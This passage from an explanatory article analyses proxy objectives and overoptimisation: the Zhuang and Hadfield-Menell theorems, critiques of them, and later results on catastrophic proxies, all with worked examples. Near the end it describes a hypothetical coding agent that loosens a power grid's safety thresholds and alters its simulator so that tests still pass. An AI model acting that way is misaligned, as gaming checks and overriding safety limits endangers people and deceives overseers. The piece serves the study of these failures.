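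Hadfield-Menell presents omission as an extreme case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, in which the employer can't observe some of the tasks at all. In an example from the economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, a garage pays its mechanics for completed repairs, so they have a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. Tying less of the mechanics' pay to repairs can reduce the temptation to mislead, but a weaker reward doesn't help with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser, which has no other aims that could compete with it.

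### Unmentioned attributes fall to their lower bounds

By Theorem 1, if the state converges to some $s^*$ during optimisation, then every attribute that the proxy objective omits is at its lower bound in $s^*$.

To see why, suppose that an unmentioned attribute were still above its lower bound at $s^*$. The optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy value. Because $C$ is strictly increasing, this would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise a mentioned attribute slightly. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so an optimiser that eventually reaches the highest feasible proxy value could not settle at $s^*$.

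Neth's example illustrates one such step. It has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and $x$ as the proxy. The state (4, 2) uses all the resources, since 16 + 4 = 20. Lowering $y$ from 2 to 1 frees 2 units, enough to raise $x$ from 4 to 4.17. The same kind of exchange is possible until $y$ can fall no further.

The theorem requires the optimiser to converge, but if several states tie for the highest proxy value, it may keep moving among them forever. If the feasible set is bounded, the unmentioned attributes still approach their lower bounds, because the optimiser gets ever closer to the states with the highest proxy value, and all of those states have the unmentioned attributes at their lower bounds.

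The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already described the effect informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Under the theorem's assumptions, this always happens, and the extreme is the minimum. The result depends mainly on the assumption that every attribute uses resources. If an unmentioned attribute helped the mentioned ones, as healthy workers help a factory's output, the optimiser might raise it.

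The proof doesn't use the true value $U$, so the unmentioned attributes fall to their lower bounds whether the person values them a great deal or hardly at all. Neth points out that the theorem also covers a proxy that measures a different quantity from the one the person values. If the person cares only about $y$, and the designer chose $x$ as the proxy because the two had always risen together, optimising $x$ still drives $y$ to its minimum.

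For the same reason, Theorem 1 alone doesn't establish any loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, the true value is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. With lower bounds of 0, the optimiser ends at (0, 5), where the true value is 10, the maximum. A unit of resources spent on $y$ is always worth twice as much as one spent on $x$, so the person would have sacrificed $x$ too.

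### Four attributes of a recommendation feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the constraint is

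$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100.$$

The true optimum sets each attribute to 5, for a total value of 20. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. If the proxy is the sum of those two and the lower bounds are 0, the optimiser raises each to $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.07, and diversity and well-being fall to 0. The true value is then 14.14, so the regret is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86.

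All four attributes are interchangeable in this example, so only the number of attributes that the proxy mentions affects the final result.

| Attributes in the proxy | Level of each one | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 5.86 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.32 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Whether the designers end up worse off than before depends on where the feed started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a feed in chronological or random order, with high diversity and well-being. Suppose diversity and well-being each start at 6, and revenue and engagement quality each start at 2, for a true value of 16. The optimiser can first use the spare attention to raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each, which brings the true value to 19.5. If it then takes equally from diversity and well-being, the true value reaches its maximum of 20 before falling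 to 14.14. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the true value also rises, levels off and falls, and it ends below its starting point for every possible pair of proxy attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to Theorem 2, their result about unlimited loss. But the constraint as printed doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because a square is increasing only for values of 0 and above. A well-being of −10 uses as much attention as a well-being of 10. Pushing well-being below 0 would therefore use resources, so even without a lower bound the optimiser would stop at 0 and the loss would stay at 5.86. No state that satisfies the constraint has a true value below −20, so the example can show only a finite loss.

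The obvious fix is to let negative values free resources, so that a well-being of −10 frees 100 units. The constraint is then strictly increasing everywhere, as the model requires. With a lower bound of −100 on every attribute, a proxy that includes only revenue leads to a true value of about −127. A proxy that includes two attributes leads to 0.5, and one that includes three leads to 74. A true value of 74 is the new optimum, because sacrificing one attribute frees enough resources for gains in the other three to outweigh the loss. A strictly increasing constraint therefore does not guarantee that every omission lowers the true value.

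### When the lower bound falls

In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, on the other hand, the loss from omitting beauty has no limit. The true value there is $x + y$, and Neth puts both lower bounds at 0. Suppose instead that the lower bound on beauty is some number $b$. The optimiser lowers $y$ to $b$ and spends everything else on $x$, so the true value ends at

$$\log_2(20 - 2^b) + b.$$

| Lower bound on $y$ | Final $x$ | True value | Regret |
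|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 | 12.3 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 | 102.3 |

The true optimum stays at 6.64 because a person maximising true value would never go near these bounds. The final $x$ also barely changes. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 raises happiness by 0.07, and lowering it from −10 to −100 raises happiness by another 0.00007. Both exchanges increase the proxy value, so the optimiser makes them.

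The loss is finite in every row of the table. When all the attributes have lower bounds, the true value can't fall below its value with every attribute at its bound. Losses become arbitrarily large only across a series of worlds with lower and lower bounds, or in a world with no lower bound on $y$. In the latter, the optimiser would keep lowering $y$ forever as $x$ rose towards $\log_2 20$, and the true value would fall without limit. Hadfield-Menell distinguishes these outcomes in Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), saying that optimising a fixed proxy either drives certain features to a minimum or runs away "unbounded if you don't hit any environmental bounds".

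### What Theorem 2 guarantees

To state their general result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation $u$-costly if it is certain to lower the true value to $u$ or below in the long run. If the proxy value approaches its highest level and stays near it, the true value must also stay at or below $u$ in the limit. If the proxy value only returns to its highest level from time to time, the true value need only come down to $u$ from time to time. Both conditions must hold for every route the optimiser could take.

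Theorem 2 states that two conditions are equivalent.

- For every number $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact.
- For every number $u$, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every attribute $k$ that it omits, there is a number $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly whenever the lower bound $b_k$ is below $B$.

In the second condition, $B$ comes last, so it can depend on $u$, the proxy and the attribute. In the proof, it also depends on the lower bounds of the other attributes. The table in the happiness and beauty example gives $B$ for several values of $u$.

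| Level of true value, $u$ | $u$-costly if the lower bound on $y$ is below |
|---|---|
| 6, as at (3, 3) | 2 |
| 4, as at (2, 2) | −0.26 |
| 0 | −4.32 |
| −100 | −104.32 |

A person who starts at (2, 2) gains slightly from optimising the proxy when beauty can't fall below 0, but loses when beauty can fall to −1. For any level of true value, there is a lower bound low enough that optimising the proxy pushes true value below that level. But the theorem doesn't show that the bounds in any actual world are that low, which is one of Neth's objections.

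Neth's restatement of the theorem requires a low bound for "some" unmentioned attribute, while the original has "every". The proof supports the original on sufficiency. If a proxy omits five attributes, a low enough bound on any one of them is enough for a large loss, even if the other four can hardly fall.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a related definition. It calls a proxy $\eta$-catastrophic if increasing the optimisation pressure without limit is certain to bring the expected true value down to $\eta$ or lower, and simply "catastrophic" if the fall is to the lowest possible true value. It describes the 2020 paper as finding conditions under which every proxy that misses one attribute is catastrophic. That overstates the result if "catastrophic" has its strict meaning. With lower bounds of 0 on happiness and −10 on beauty,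 the lowest possible true value is −10, but the optimiser ends at −5.7 because it raises happiness.

### Compactness

A set of states is compact if it is closed, meaning that it includes its own edge, and bounded. The set here is automatically closed because $U$ and $C$ are continuous, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. If you keep changing the world in any one direction, the result must eventually either violate the constraint on $C$ or have utility below $u$. The set is defined without the lower bounds, so it includes states that the optimiser can't reach.

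With happiness and beauty, neither attribute can exceed $\log_2 20$, about 4.32, because a higher value would use more than 20 units of resources by itself. If the two must add up to at least $u$, neither can be below $u - 4.32$. All the states worth at least $u$ therefore fit inside a finite square, for any $u$.

With the constraint $x + y \le 5$ and the true value $x + 2y$, the set is not compact. The state can move from (0, 2) to (−20, 12) to (−200, 102) and so on without limit. Each of these states satisfies the constraint and has a true value of 4.

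Without compactness, some omissions may be harmless while others are as costly as before. In the table, both attributes have the same lower bound.

| Lower bound | True value if the proxy is $y$ | True value if the proxy is $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| −10 | 20 | −5 |
| −100 | 110 | −95 |

Omitting $x$ does no harm, and lowering the bounds even raises the true value, because the optimiser can convert more of $x$ into something worth twice as much. Omitting $y$ leads to losses that grow without limit. Compactness guarantees that every omission is harmful, as it is for $y$.

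### Both directions of the proof

Suppose first that the sets are compact, and choose a level $u$, a proxy and an attribute $k$ that the proxy omits. Call a state acceptable if it satisfies the resource constraint, has a true value of at least $u$, and meets the lower bounds on all attributes other than $k$. The acceptable states form a compact set. If this set is empty, the true value is below $u$ everywhere. Otherwise, some acceptable state has the highest proxy value, because a continuous function attains a maximum on any nonempty compact set.

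If the lower bound on $k$ is low enough, the optimiser can lower $k$ a little from that state and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any acceptable state. An optimiser that approaches the highest feasible proxy value must therefore eventually exceed the highest proxy value of any acceptable state. While the proxy value stays above that level, the true value is below $u$.

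In the example with happiness and beauty, when $u = 0$, the acceptable state with the most happiness is about (4.32, −4.32). If beauty can fall further, the optimiser will eventually raise happiness, $x$, past that level, where every feasible state has a negative true value. This happens whatever route the optimiser takes, so a more careful search method would not help unless it stopped before reaching the proxy's maximum.

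To prove the other direction, we assume the set is not compact and look for a proxy that isn't costly. If the set is unbounded, there is a sequence of feasible states, all with utility at least $u$, along which some attribute $k$ rises or falls without limit.

If $k$ rises, the proxy can be $k$ alone. An optimiser can increase it without limit by visiting the states in the sequence in order. To move from one state to the next, it first lowers each attribute to the smaller of its two values and then raises attributes where needed, so it never runs out of resources. The true value may drop on the way, but it returns to at least $u$ at each state in the sequence, so it never stays below $u$ permanently.

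If $k$ falls, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a proxy that depends on every attribute except $k$ and gives later states in the sequence higher scores. They define it on the sequence and extend it to all other states with Tietze's theorem. This step is incomplete as printed, because the proxy must be strictly increasing and Tietze's theorem guarantees only that the extension is continuous. This direction of the proof also lets attributes fall without limit, so it omits the lower bounds that the paper's theorem is about.

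These gaps don't affect the proof that compactness makes omissions harmful. The converse is also a weaker result, since it needs only one proxy and one route on which the true value keeps recovering. A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper thought that Theorem 2 came close to restating its own assumption. In the reviewer's paraphrase, moving arbitrarily far can fail to make true value arbitrarily low only if it is possible to move arbitrarily far without making true value arbitrarily low. This is a fair description of the converse. The main direction contains a little more, because it covers every incomplete proxy and every route, and it shows that a single low bound is enough to cause the harm.

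### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition on the exchange between attributes. They define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

The sensitivity of an attribute is the true value gained for each additional unit of resources spent on it. It changes with the state of the world. With happiness and beauty, the sensitivity of $x$ is $1/(2^x \ln 2)$, and $y$ has the same formula. At the true optimum, both sensitivities are 0.144, so moving a small amount of resources from one attribute to the other gains nothing.

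When an optimiser with the proxy $x$ has pushed beauty down to −10, the sensitivity of beauty is about 1,480 and that of happiness is 0.07. Returning a very small amount of resources to beauty would yield about 20,000 times as much true value as spending it on happiness. The proxy doesn't depend on beauty, so the optimiser never does this. (One of the paper's remedies is for the designer to revise the proxy as the sensitivities change.)

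Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together are enough for compactness.

- As any attribute increases, its sensitivity never rises, and it tends to 0.
- The true value and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- For every attribute, the derivative $\partial C/\partial s_i$ is always at least some fixed positive number.

Suppose we measure each attribute by the resources it uses. The constraint then says that the attributes together can't use more than a fixed total. Sensitivity is the change in true value per additional unit of resources. As the optimiser moves more resources into the mentioned attributes, the value of each additional unit there shrinks towards 0. Each unit it takes from an unmentioned attribute reduces true value by at least as much as the first unit did. So the exchange eventually causes a net loss, which keeps growing at a steady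 rate or faster.

This change of units also completes the proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that along every ray the state eventually exceeds the resource limit or becomes worth less than $u$. This isn't enough to prove boundedness, because an unbounded set that curves, as a parabola does, can contain no ray. But when we measure attributes by the resources they use, the set of states worth at least $u$ is convex, because the slopes never rise, and a closed convex set that contains no ray must be bounded. The conference reviewer wondered whether the paper's results were just linear ones with the axes stretched, but guessed that this wasn't quite true. The constraint in Proposition 1, at least, does become linear when the axes are stretched.

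The sensitivity of an attribute can fall because each additional unit adds less value or because it uses more of the budget. In the happiness and beauty example, each unit has the same value but uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Suppose instead that the budget is $x + y \le 10$ and the true value is $-2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$. Each unit then uses the same amount of the budget but does half as much good as the one before. The true optimum is (5, 5), with a value of about −0.06. An optimiser with the proxy $x$ pushes $y$ to its lower bound, which gives a true value of about −1 if the bound is 0 and about −1,024 if it is −10. The loss roughly doubles each time the bound is lowered by one unit, so a bound of −100 would give a true value of about $-1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

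Hadfield-Menell describes diminishing returns and shared resources as fairly general conditions, and suggests this may be why overoptimisation is so common. Many goods have diminishing returns. The requirement for separate terms is more restrictive because it excludes attributes that are valuable mainly in combination, such as a bicycle's two wheels. Only Proposition 1 depends on this requirement, though. Theorems 1 and 2 hold for values that combine in any way.

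The three conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. The example with happiness and beauty fails the third, because the resources needed for a unit of beauty shrink towards 0 as beauty falls. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 frees nearly one unit of resources, and lowering it further without limit would free only 0.001 more. The set of states worth at least $u$ is still compact, as the finite square showed.

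The first condition fails when returns and costs are both constant. If the constraint is $x + y \le 5$ and the true value is $x + 2y$, the sensitivity is 1 for $x$ and 2 for $y$ in every state. Exchanging a unit of $x$ for a unit of $y$ therefore changes the true value by the same amount, however many units have already been exchanged.

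## Objections to the model, and other conditions under which a proxy makes things worse

Under Theorem 2, omitting any attribute from the proxy can lead to a loss of any size, provided that compactness holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Critics have questioned both conditions, along with the assumption that every attribute uses resources. Later work proposes weaker conditions under which optimising a proxy still does harm, and describes harmful proxies that include every attribute.

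### Low bounds, bounded values and the long run

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in their introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off". This claim leaves out the condition on lower bounds. In the happiness and beauty example, where $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and beauty can't fall below 0, an optimiser that starts at (2, 2) and maximises happiness raises true value from 4 to 4.25. Neth concludes that compactness is in one way too weak, because it can hold even when optimising the proxy raises true value.

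A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper took the main theorem to mean that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly "if there is an arbitrarily poor area of the space". Such a region is necessary, because an optimiser can only reach true values that some feasible state has, but it isn't sufficient. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are each at least −100, $x + y \le 5$ and the true value is $x + 2y$, the worst feasible state has a value of −300. An optimiser that maximises the proxy $y$ still reaches a true value of 110, the highest available.

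Neth also finds compactness too strong, because it excludes any true value function that is bounded below. If true value never falls below some $u$, then the set of feasible states with true value at least $u$ includes every feasible state. That set is unbounded, and so not compact, because lowering an attribute never breaks the resource constraint. This is a serious restriction, since in a Markov decision process with rewards between 0 and 1, for instance, every return lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

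For example, Neth replaces the true value $x + y$ with $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$, which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. This changes neither the true optimum nor the proxy's choice. If beauty can fall to −10, optimising happiness gives a true value of 0.003 when 0.999 was available. The proxy does almost as badly as possible, but Theorem 2 doesn't apply because compactness fails.

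This gap is easy to close by requiring compactness only above the lowest possible value. The theorem would then cover bounded utilities too, with the conclusion that true value can come as close as you like to the worst. This works because the proof that compactness makes omissions harmful deals with one level of true value at a time, so it needs a bounded set only at that level. In Neth's example, the set is bounded for every $u$ above 0, so a low enough bound on beauty brings true value down to any such $u$. For $u = 0.01$, the bound has to be about −8.9.

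The objection about timing is harder to answer. The theorem describes only where optimisation ends, and much of the harm may come from exchanges that hardly raise the proxy. Suppose an optimiser wastes no resources and stops once happiness is within 0.01 of its limit. Beauty is then about −2.9 and true value about 1.5, even if beauty could fall much further. Continuing until beauty reached −100 would raise happiness by less than 0.01 and lower true value by about 97. Neth accepts that the results concern only the long run, but thinks it foolish to hope we will all be dead before the harm arrives.

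Neth notes two further simplifications. In the model, only the optimiser changes the world. Other people or natural events might keep an unmentioned attribute from reaching its lower bound, though they could just as well push it down. The model also leaves out uncertainty, but this is easier to fix. If each number stands for the expected level of an attribute, the theorems still hold, although true value then can't depend on how the attributes vary together.

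Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper rejected the setup altogether, arguing that it assumes an agent that can take arbitrary actions, whereas engineers build systems for limited tasks and test each objective before using it. That description fit AI better in 2020 than it does now. The reviewer also doubted that a single number can represent human preferences over broad tasks.

### Gains that use no resources

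A third reviewer complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". The most important of these is the assumption about the resource constraint, under which raising an attribute the proxy omits always uses resources and lowering one always frees some.

Suppose instead that a factory's output $x$ and its workers' health $y$ must satisfy

$$x + (y-3)^2 \le 4.$$

When health is below 3, sickness reduces output. Above 3, improving health takes time and money away from production. If the true value is output plus health, $x + y$, the true optimum is (3.75, 3.5), with a value of 7.25. An optimiser that maximises output alone settles at (4, 3), with a value of 7. The regret is 0.25, and lowering the bound on health doesn't change it, because letting health fall below 3 frees no resources.

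The compactness condition holds in this example, so only the shape of the constraint prevents a large loss. Maintenance and customers' trust probably behave like the workers' health, since a firm that neglects them eventually produces or sells less. Optimising a proxy that omits them therefore still preserves them up to the point where they stop contributing to the proxy, but it doesn't preserve attributes that contribute nothing to it.

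### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that use the world's actual lower bounds. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, an optimiser that converges drives all unmentioned attributes to their lower bounds. Under Minimal Balance, the resulting state cannot be a true optimum, so regret is positive.

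Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned attribute $k$ starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with $k$ at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. An optimiser that converges ends in one of those worse states, so it leaves the world worse than before. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state and so can't have $k$ at its lower bound.

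In the happiness and beauty example with lower bounds of 0, the true optimum has a beauty of 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds. The best state without beauty has a value of 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for a start at (3, 3), which has a higher value of 6, and fails for a start at (2, 2), which has a lower value of 4.

Minimal Balance can fail when compactness holds. In Neth's example, the constraint is $2^{x+3} + 2^y \le 20$, the true value is $x + 2y$ and the proxy omits $x$. With lower bounds of 0, the true optimum is at $x = 0$, so the omission does no harm. If $x$ could fall to −10, optimising the same proxy would give a true value of −1.4, when 7.2 was possible. Compactness ignores the lower bounds, so it holds in both cases, but Minimal Balance holds only in the second.

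The new conditions also depend less on how we measure true value. Multiplying true value by a positive number or adding a constant preserves compactness, but other rescalings can destroy it, as the version between 0 and 1 did. Actual Balance uses true value only to compare states with the start, so any rescaling that keeps the states in the same order preserves it. Minimal Balance uses true value only to identify the best states, so it still holds even if a rescaling reorders all the others.

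Actual Balance requires only a judgement about which states are worse than the present one, and Neth points out that the ranking need not be complete. This partly answers the reviewer who doubted that one number can represent preferences. But neither Actual Balance nor Minimal Balance establishes how large a loss is. For example, if beauty counts only a tenth as much as happiness, Minimal Balance still holds, but the regret is only 0.02 when the highest true value is 4.27.

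Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. On this view, the best settlement would give something to at least some of those whom the proxy doesn't represent. The comparison is loose, because true value need not treat attributes fairly. But Minimal Balance is a weak condition, requiring only that the best outcome give at least one omitted attribute more than its lowest possible level. It would be surprising if this failed for a proxy that leaves out most of what people care about.

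Actual Balance is more demanding because it requires that no improvement elsewhere can compensate for reducing $k$ to its minimum. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If the significance of each paper falls to the minimum, the department's research is worse than before, however many papers it publishes. The condition is plausible for goods that nothing else can replace, such as Midas's food. It also requires the starting state to be reasonably good. An agent that begins training with random behaviour often has little true value to lose, so the condition is more plausible for an institution that already works.

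Optimising a proxy can be harmful even when Actual Balance fails. In the recommendation feed, maximising revenue and engagement quality lowers true value from 16 to 14.14 when diversity and well-being start high. Actual Balance fails here because a feed with no well-being and the other three attributes at 5.77 has a value of 17.32, which is higher than at the start, as does a feed with no diversity and the other three at 5.77. A weaker condition that compares the start only with states where every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound would be enough. The best of those states has a value of 14.14, which is below the starting value.

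Both of Neth's conditions rely on Theorem 1, so they also require its assumption about resources. Suppose the factory starts at (3.5, 3), with a value of 6.5, and health can't fall below 0. Any state with health at 0 has a value of −5 or less, so Actual Balance holds. Maximising output still raises true value to 7.

### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

A designer might test the proxy against the true objective and reject it if the two disagree too often. Cross and colleagues study whether a proxy that passes this test can still lead to the worst outcome.

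They model optimisation as a shift of probability between states. An optimiser starts from an initial distribution that covers all states. As its power grows, the average proxy value never falls, and nearly all the probability moves to states with a proxy value close to the highest possible. A proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic if the average true value ends at $\eta$ or below for every initial distribution and every such optimiser. It is catastrophic if $\eta$ is the lowest true value in the world. Regret is then at least the highest true value minus $\eta$. (The paper calls this difference the maximum regret, but it is the minimum.)

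In the finite version, all values lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the proxy and the true value may differ. If no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass a test that allows even one error. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and therefore four states. The true values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a collision, 0. A proxy that copies the first three values and gives the collision a 1 is wrong about only one state, but maximising it causes the collision. With 20 switches, there are more than a million states, and the test would have to show that the proxy is right about all of them.

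If some states have a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy needs more errors, because it has to lower the score of every perfect state as well as raise the score of a worst one. With 1,000 perfect states, that takes 1,001 errors, provided that true value has at least three levels. This is only partly reassuring, because the definition of a catastrophic proxy requires every optimiser to end up in the worst states. A single error is enough to make a worst state tie with the perfect ones, and an optimiser that breaks ties badly will still choose it.

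The continuous version has no safe level of accuracy. A state is a point in the $n$-dimensional unit cube, and the true value $f$ and the proxy $g$ are continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. The test draws states at random from a distribution with a density, and $g$ passes if the probability that it differs from $f$ by more than $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that for every $f$, some catastrophic proxy passes, however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

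The construction adds a narrow cone to the true value function $f$ at a state $b$ whose true value is 0. It first trims $f$ at both ends so that it runs from $\lambda$ to $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at most $\alpha/2$. This changes no value by more than $\alpha/2$ and leaves no state with a value of 1. The cone around $b$ then rises to 1, and a second cone elsewhere goes down to 0 because the proxy has to cover the whole range. The proxy's unique maximum is now at $b$, the worst state. The proxy differs from $f$ by more than $\alpha$ only inside the cones, and narrowing them reduces the chance that the test will detect the error.

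For example, in a one-dimensional world with uniform sampling, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, two cones with a radius of 0.002 cover 0.8 per cent of the states, so the proxy passes. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper had already objected that research on adversarial inputs shows that very small differences can cause significant losses. The spike is an extreme case of this.

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over proxies. One candidate gives simpler functions a higher probability, but simplicity depends on the computer used to define it, and that choice can make a given function's probability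 as large or small as you like.

The spike in the one-dimensional example does look contrived, with a slope of nearly 500. In ten dimensions it can be much wider. A ball of radius 0.49 at the centre of the cube almost touches the faces but fills only 0.2 per cent of the volume. If the worst state were at the centre, the proxy could rise towards it from the edge of the ball with a slope of about 2 and still pass the same test. Smoothness alone therefore gives little protection when states have many dimensions.

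A uniform limit on the error would rule out these spikes, because the regret could then be at most twice the limit. But no finite sample of states can establish such a limit without further assumptions about the proxy and the true value.

### The right attributes with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every attribute. A trade-off proxy increases with each attribute that people value, but may trade them off at different rates than people would. Optimising it leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible set is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true value of $\eta$ or less.

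To show that one frontier state with a true value as low as $\eta$ is enough for some proxy to be $\eta$-catastrophic, the proof uses a proxy with a level surface that touches the feasible set only at that state. This surface may have to be curved, because a weighted sum of attributes can't single out every point on every frontier. Conversely, a strictly increasing proxy always reaches its highest value on the frontier, and some optimiser settles there. If no frontier state has a true value as low as $\eta$, the proxy can't be $\eta$-catastrophic.

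In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Cheap ingredients allow more meals but make customers less satisfied. Under some trade-off proxies, the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely.

If happiness and beauty both have lower bounds of 0, the frontier is a curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and true value is lowest at the two ends. The worst trade-off proxy therefore leads to a true value of 4.25, the same as a proxy that omits beauty. The weighted sum $x + wy$ has this effect when $w$ is less than 1/19, because spending the last unit of resources on happiness then always raises the proxy more than spending it on beauty, so beauty falls to 0.

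How wrong the weights have to be depends on the returns. If beauty can fall to −10, omitting it from the proxy leads to a true value of −5.7. Giving it a twentieth of its proper weight leads to a beauty of −0.07 and a true value of 4.2. Beauty would fall all the way to −10 only if its weight were less than 1 in 20,000. Including beauty in the proxy, even with a very poor weight, therefore avoids nearly all of the extra loss.

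With constant returns, including an attribute in the proxy may make no difference. If $x + y \le 5$ and the true value is $x + 2y$, optimising a proxy that weights $x$ only slightly more than $y$ drives $y$ to its lower bound, just as omitting $y$ would.

Optimising a trade-off proxy can lead to the lowest true value only if the worst feasible state is also on the frontier. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus-shaped feasible set where this happens, but admit that such shapes are not very natural. In the example of happiness and beauty, the worst state is (0, 0), and optimising a trade-off proxy would never lead there while resources are left.

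### How much information a safe proxy must carry

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put a lower limit on the information a designer must supply to make a proxy safe. A "consequentialist" objective scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. In their model, the designer first fixes the proxy, and a very capable agent then learns its environment and maximises that proxy. The true reward and the environment are both random, so the result concerns averages over many possible cases.

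Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the best policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the true one and might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if its average true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between these baselines.

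Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it maximises a proxy that rewards having few outages and passing simulation tests, it may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modify the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but couldn't list them all in advance.

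The bound is

$$I(R;\tilde{R}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2\big),$$

where $I(R;\tilde{R})$ is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best unrelated reward. The function $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with the given probabilities of heads,

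$$d(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

If the proxy carries fewer bits than this, the average true reward is below the threshold.

The factor $d$ is large if safe outcomes are rare, since finding one then takes more information. The factor $1/p$ is there because many outcomes turn out to be impossible. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over environments. The largest attainability of any outcome is $p$. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs something like a list of a million safe outcomes, so that one of them is likely to be attainable.

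To make the multiplication clearer, suppose that each outcome is safe with a probability of 0.01 and attainable with a probability of one in a million, all independently. Suppose also that policies chosen blindly are safe 90 per cent of the time, and that the threshold is 50 per cent. We can represent attainability by sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups and picking one group to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one it will be.

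The agent takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group. To reach the threshold, the proxy must give its highest reward to a safe outcome in about half of the groups, whereas chance alone would achieve this in one group in a hundred. Raising the share to about half takes an average of at least 2.3 bits per group. The groups' true rewards are independent, so information about one doesn't help with another, and the total is at least 2.3 million bits.

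That is only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that a realistic figure would be prohibitive, because specifying a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But $d$ measures the information needed to find any safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe one completely. If one outcome in a billion is safe and one in a billion is attainable, the toy bound is about 14 billion bits, or 1.7 gigabytes. For $d$ to reach terabytes, the share of safe outcomes would have to be so small that it had trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

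### Whether generalisation lowers the requirement

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that a blackout at noon is terrible reveals nothing about a blackout a minute later. Real reward models rely on similarities between outcomes, and a short rule such as "avoid blackouts" covers an enormous number of them. The claim in the abstract that the results apply to any objective from modern AI development is therefore too strong.

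Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but $p$ is now the largest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the average probability with which a well-informed agent can reach some outcome in it.

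They argue that this changes little. If each policy leads to one certain outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, then a cell is no easier to reach than any outcome in it. A factor of a million or a billion would stay the same.

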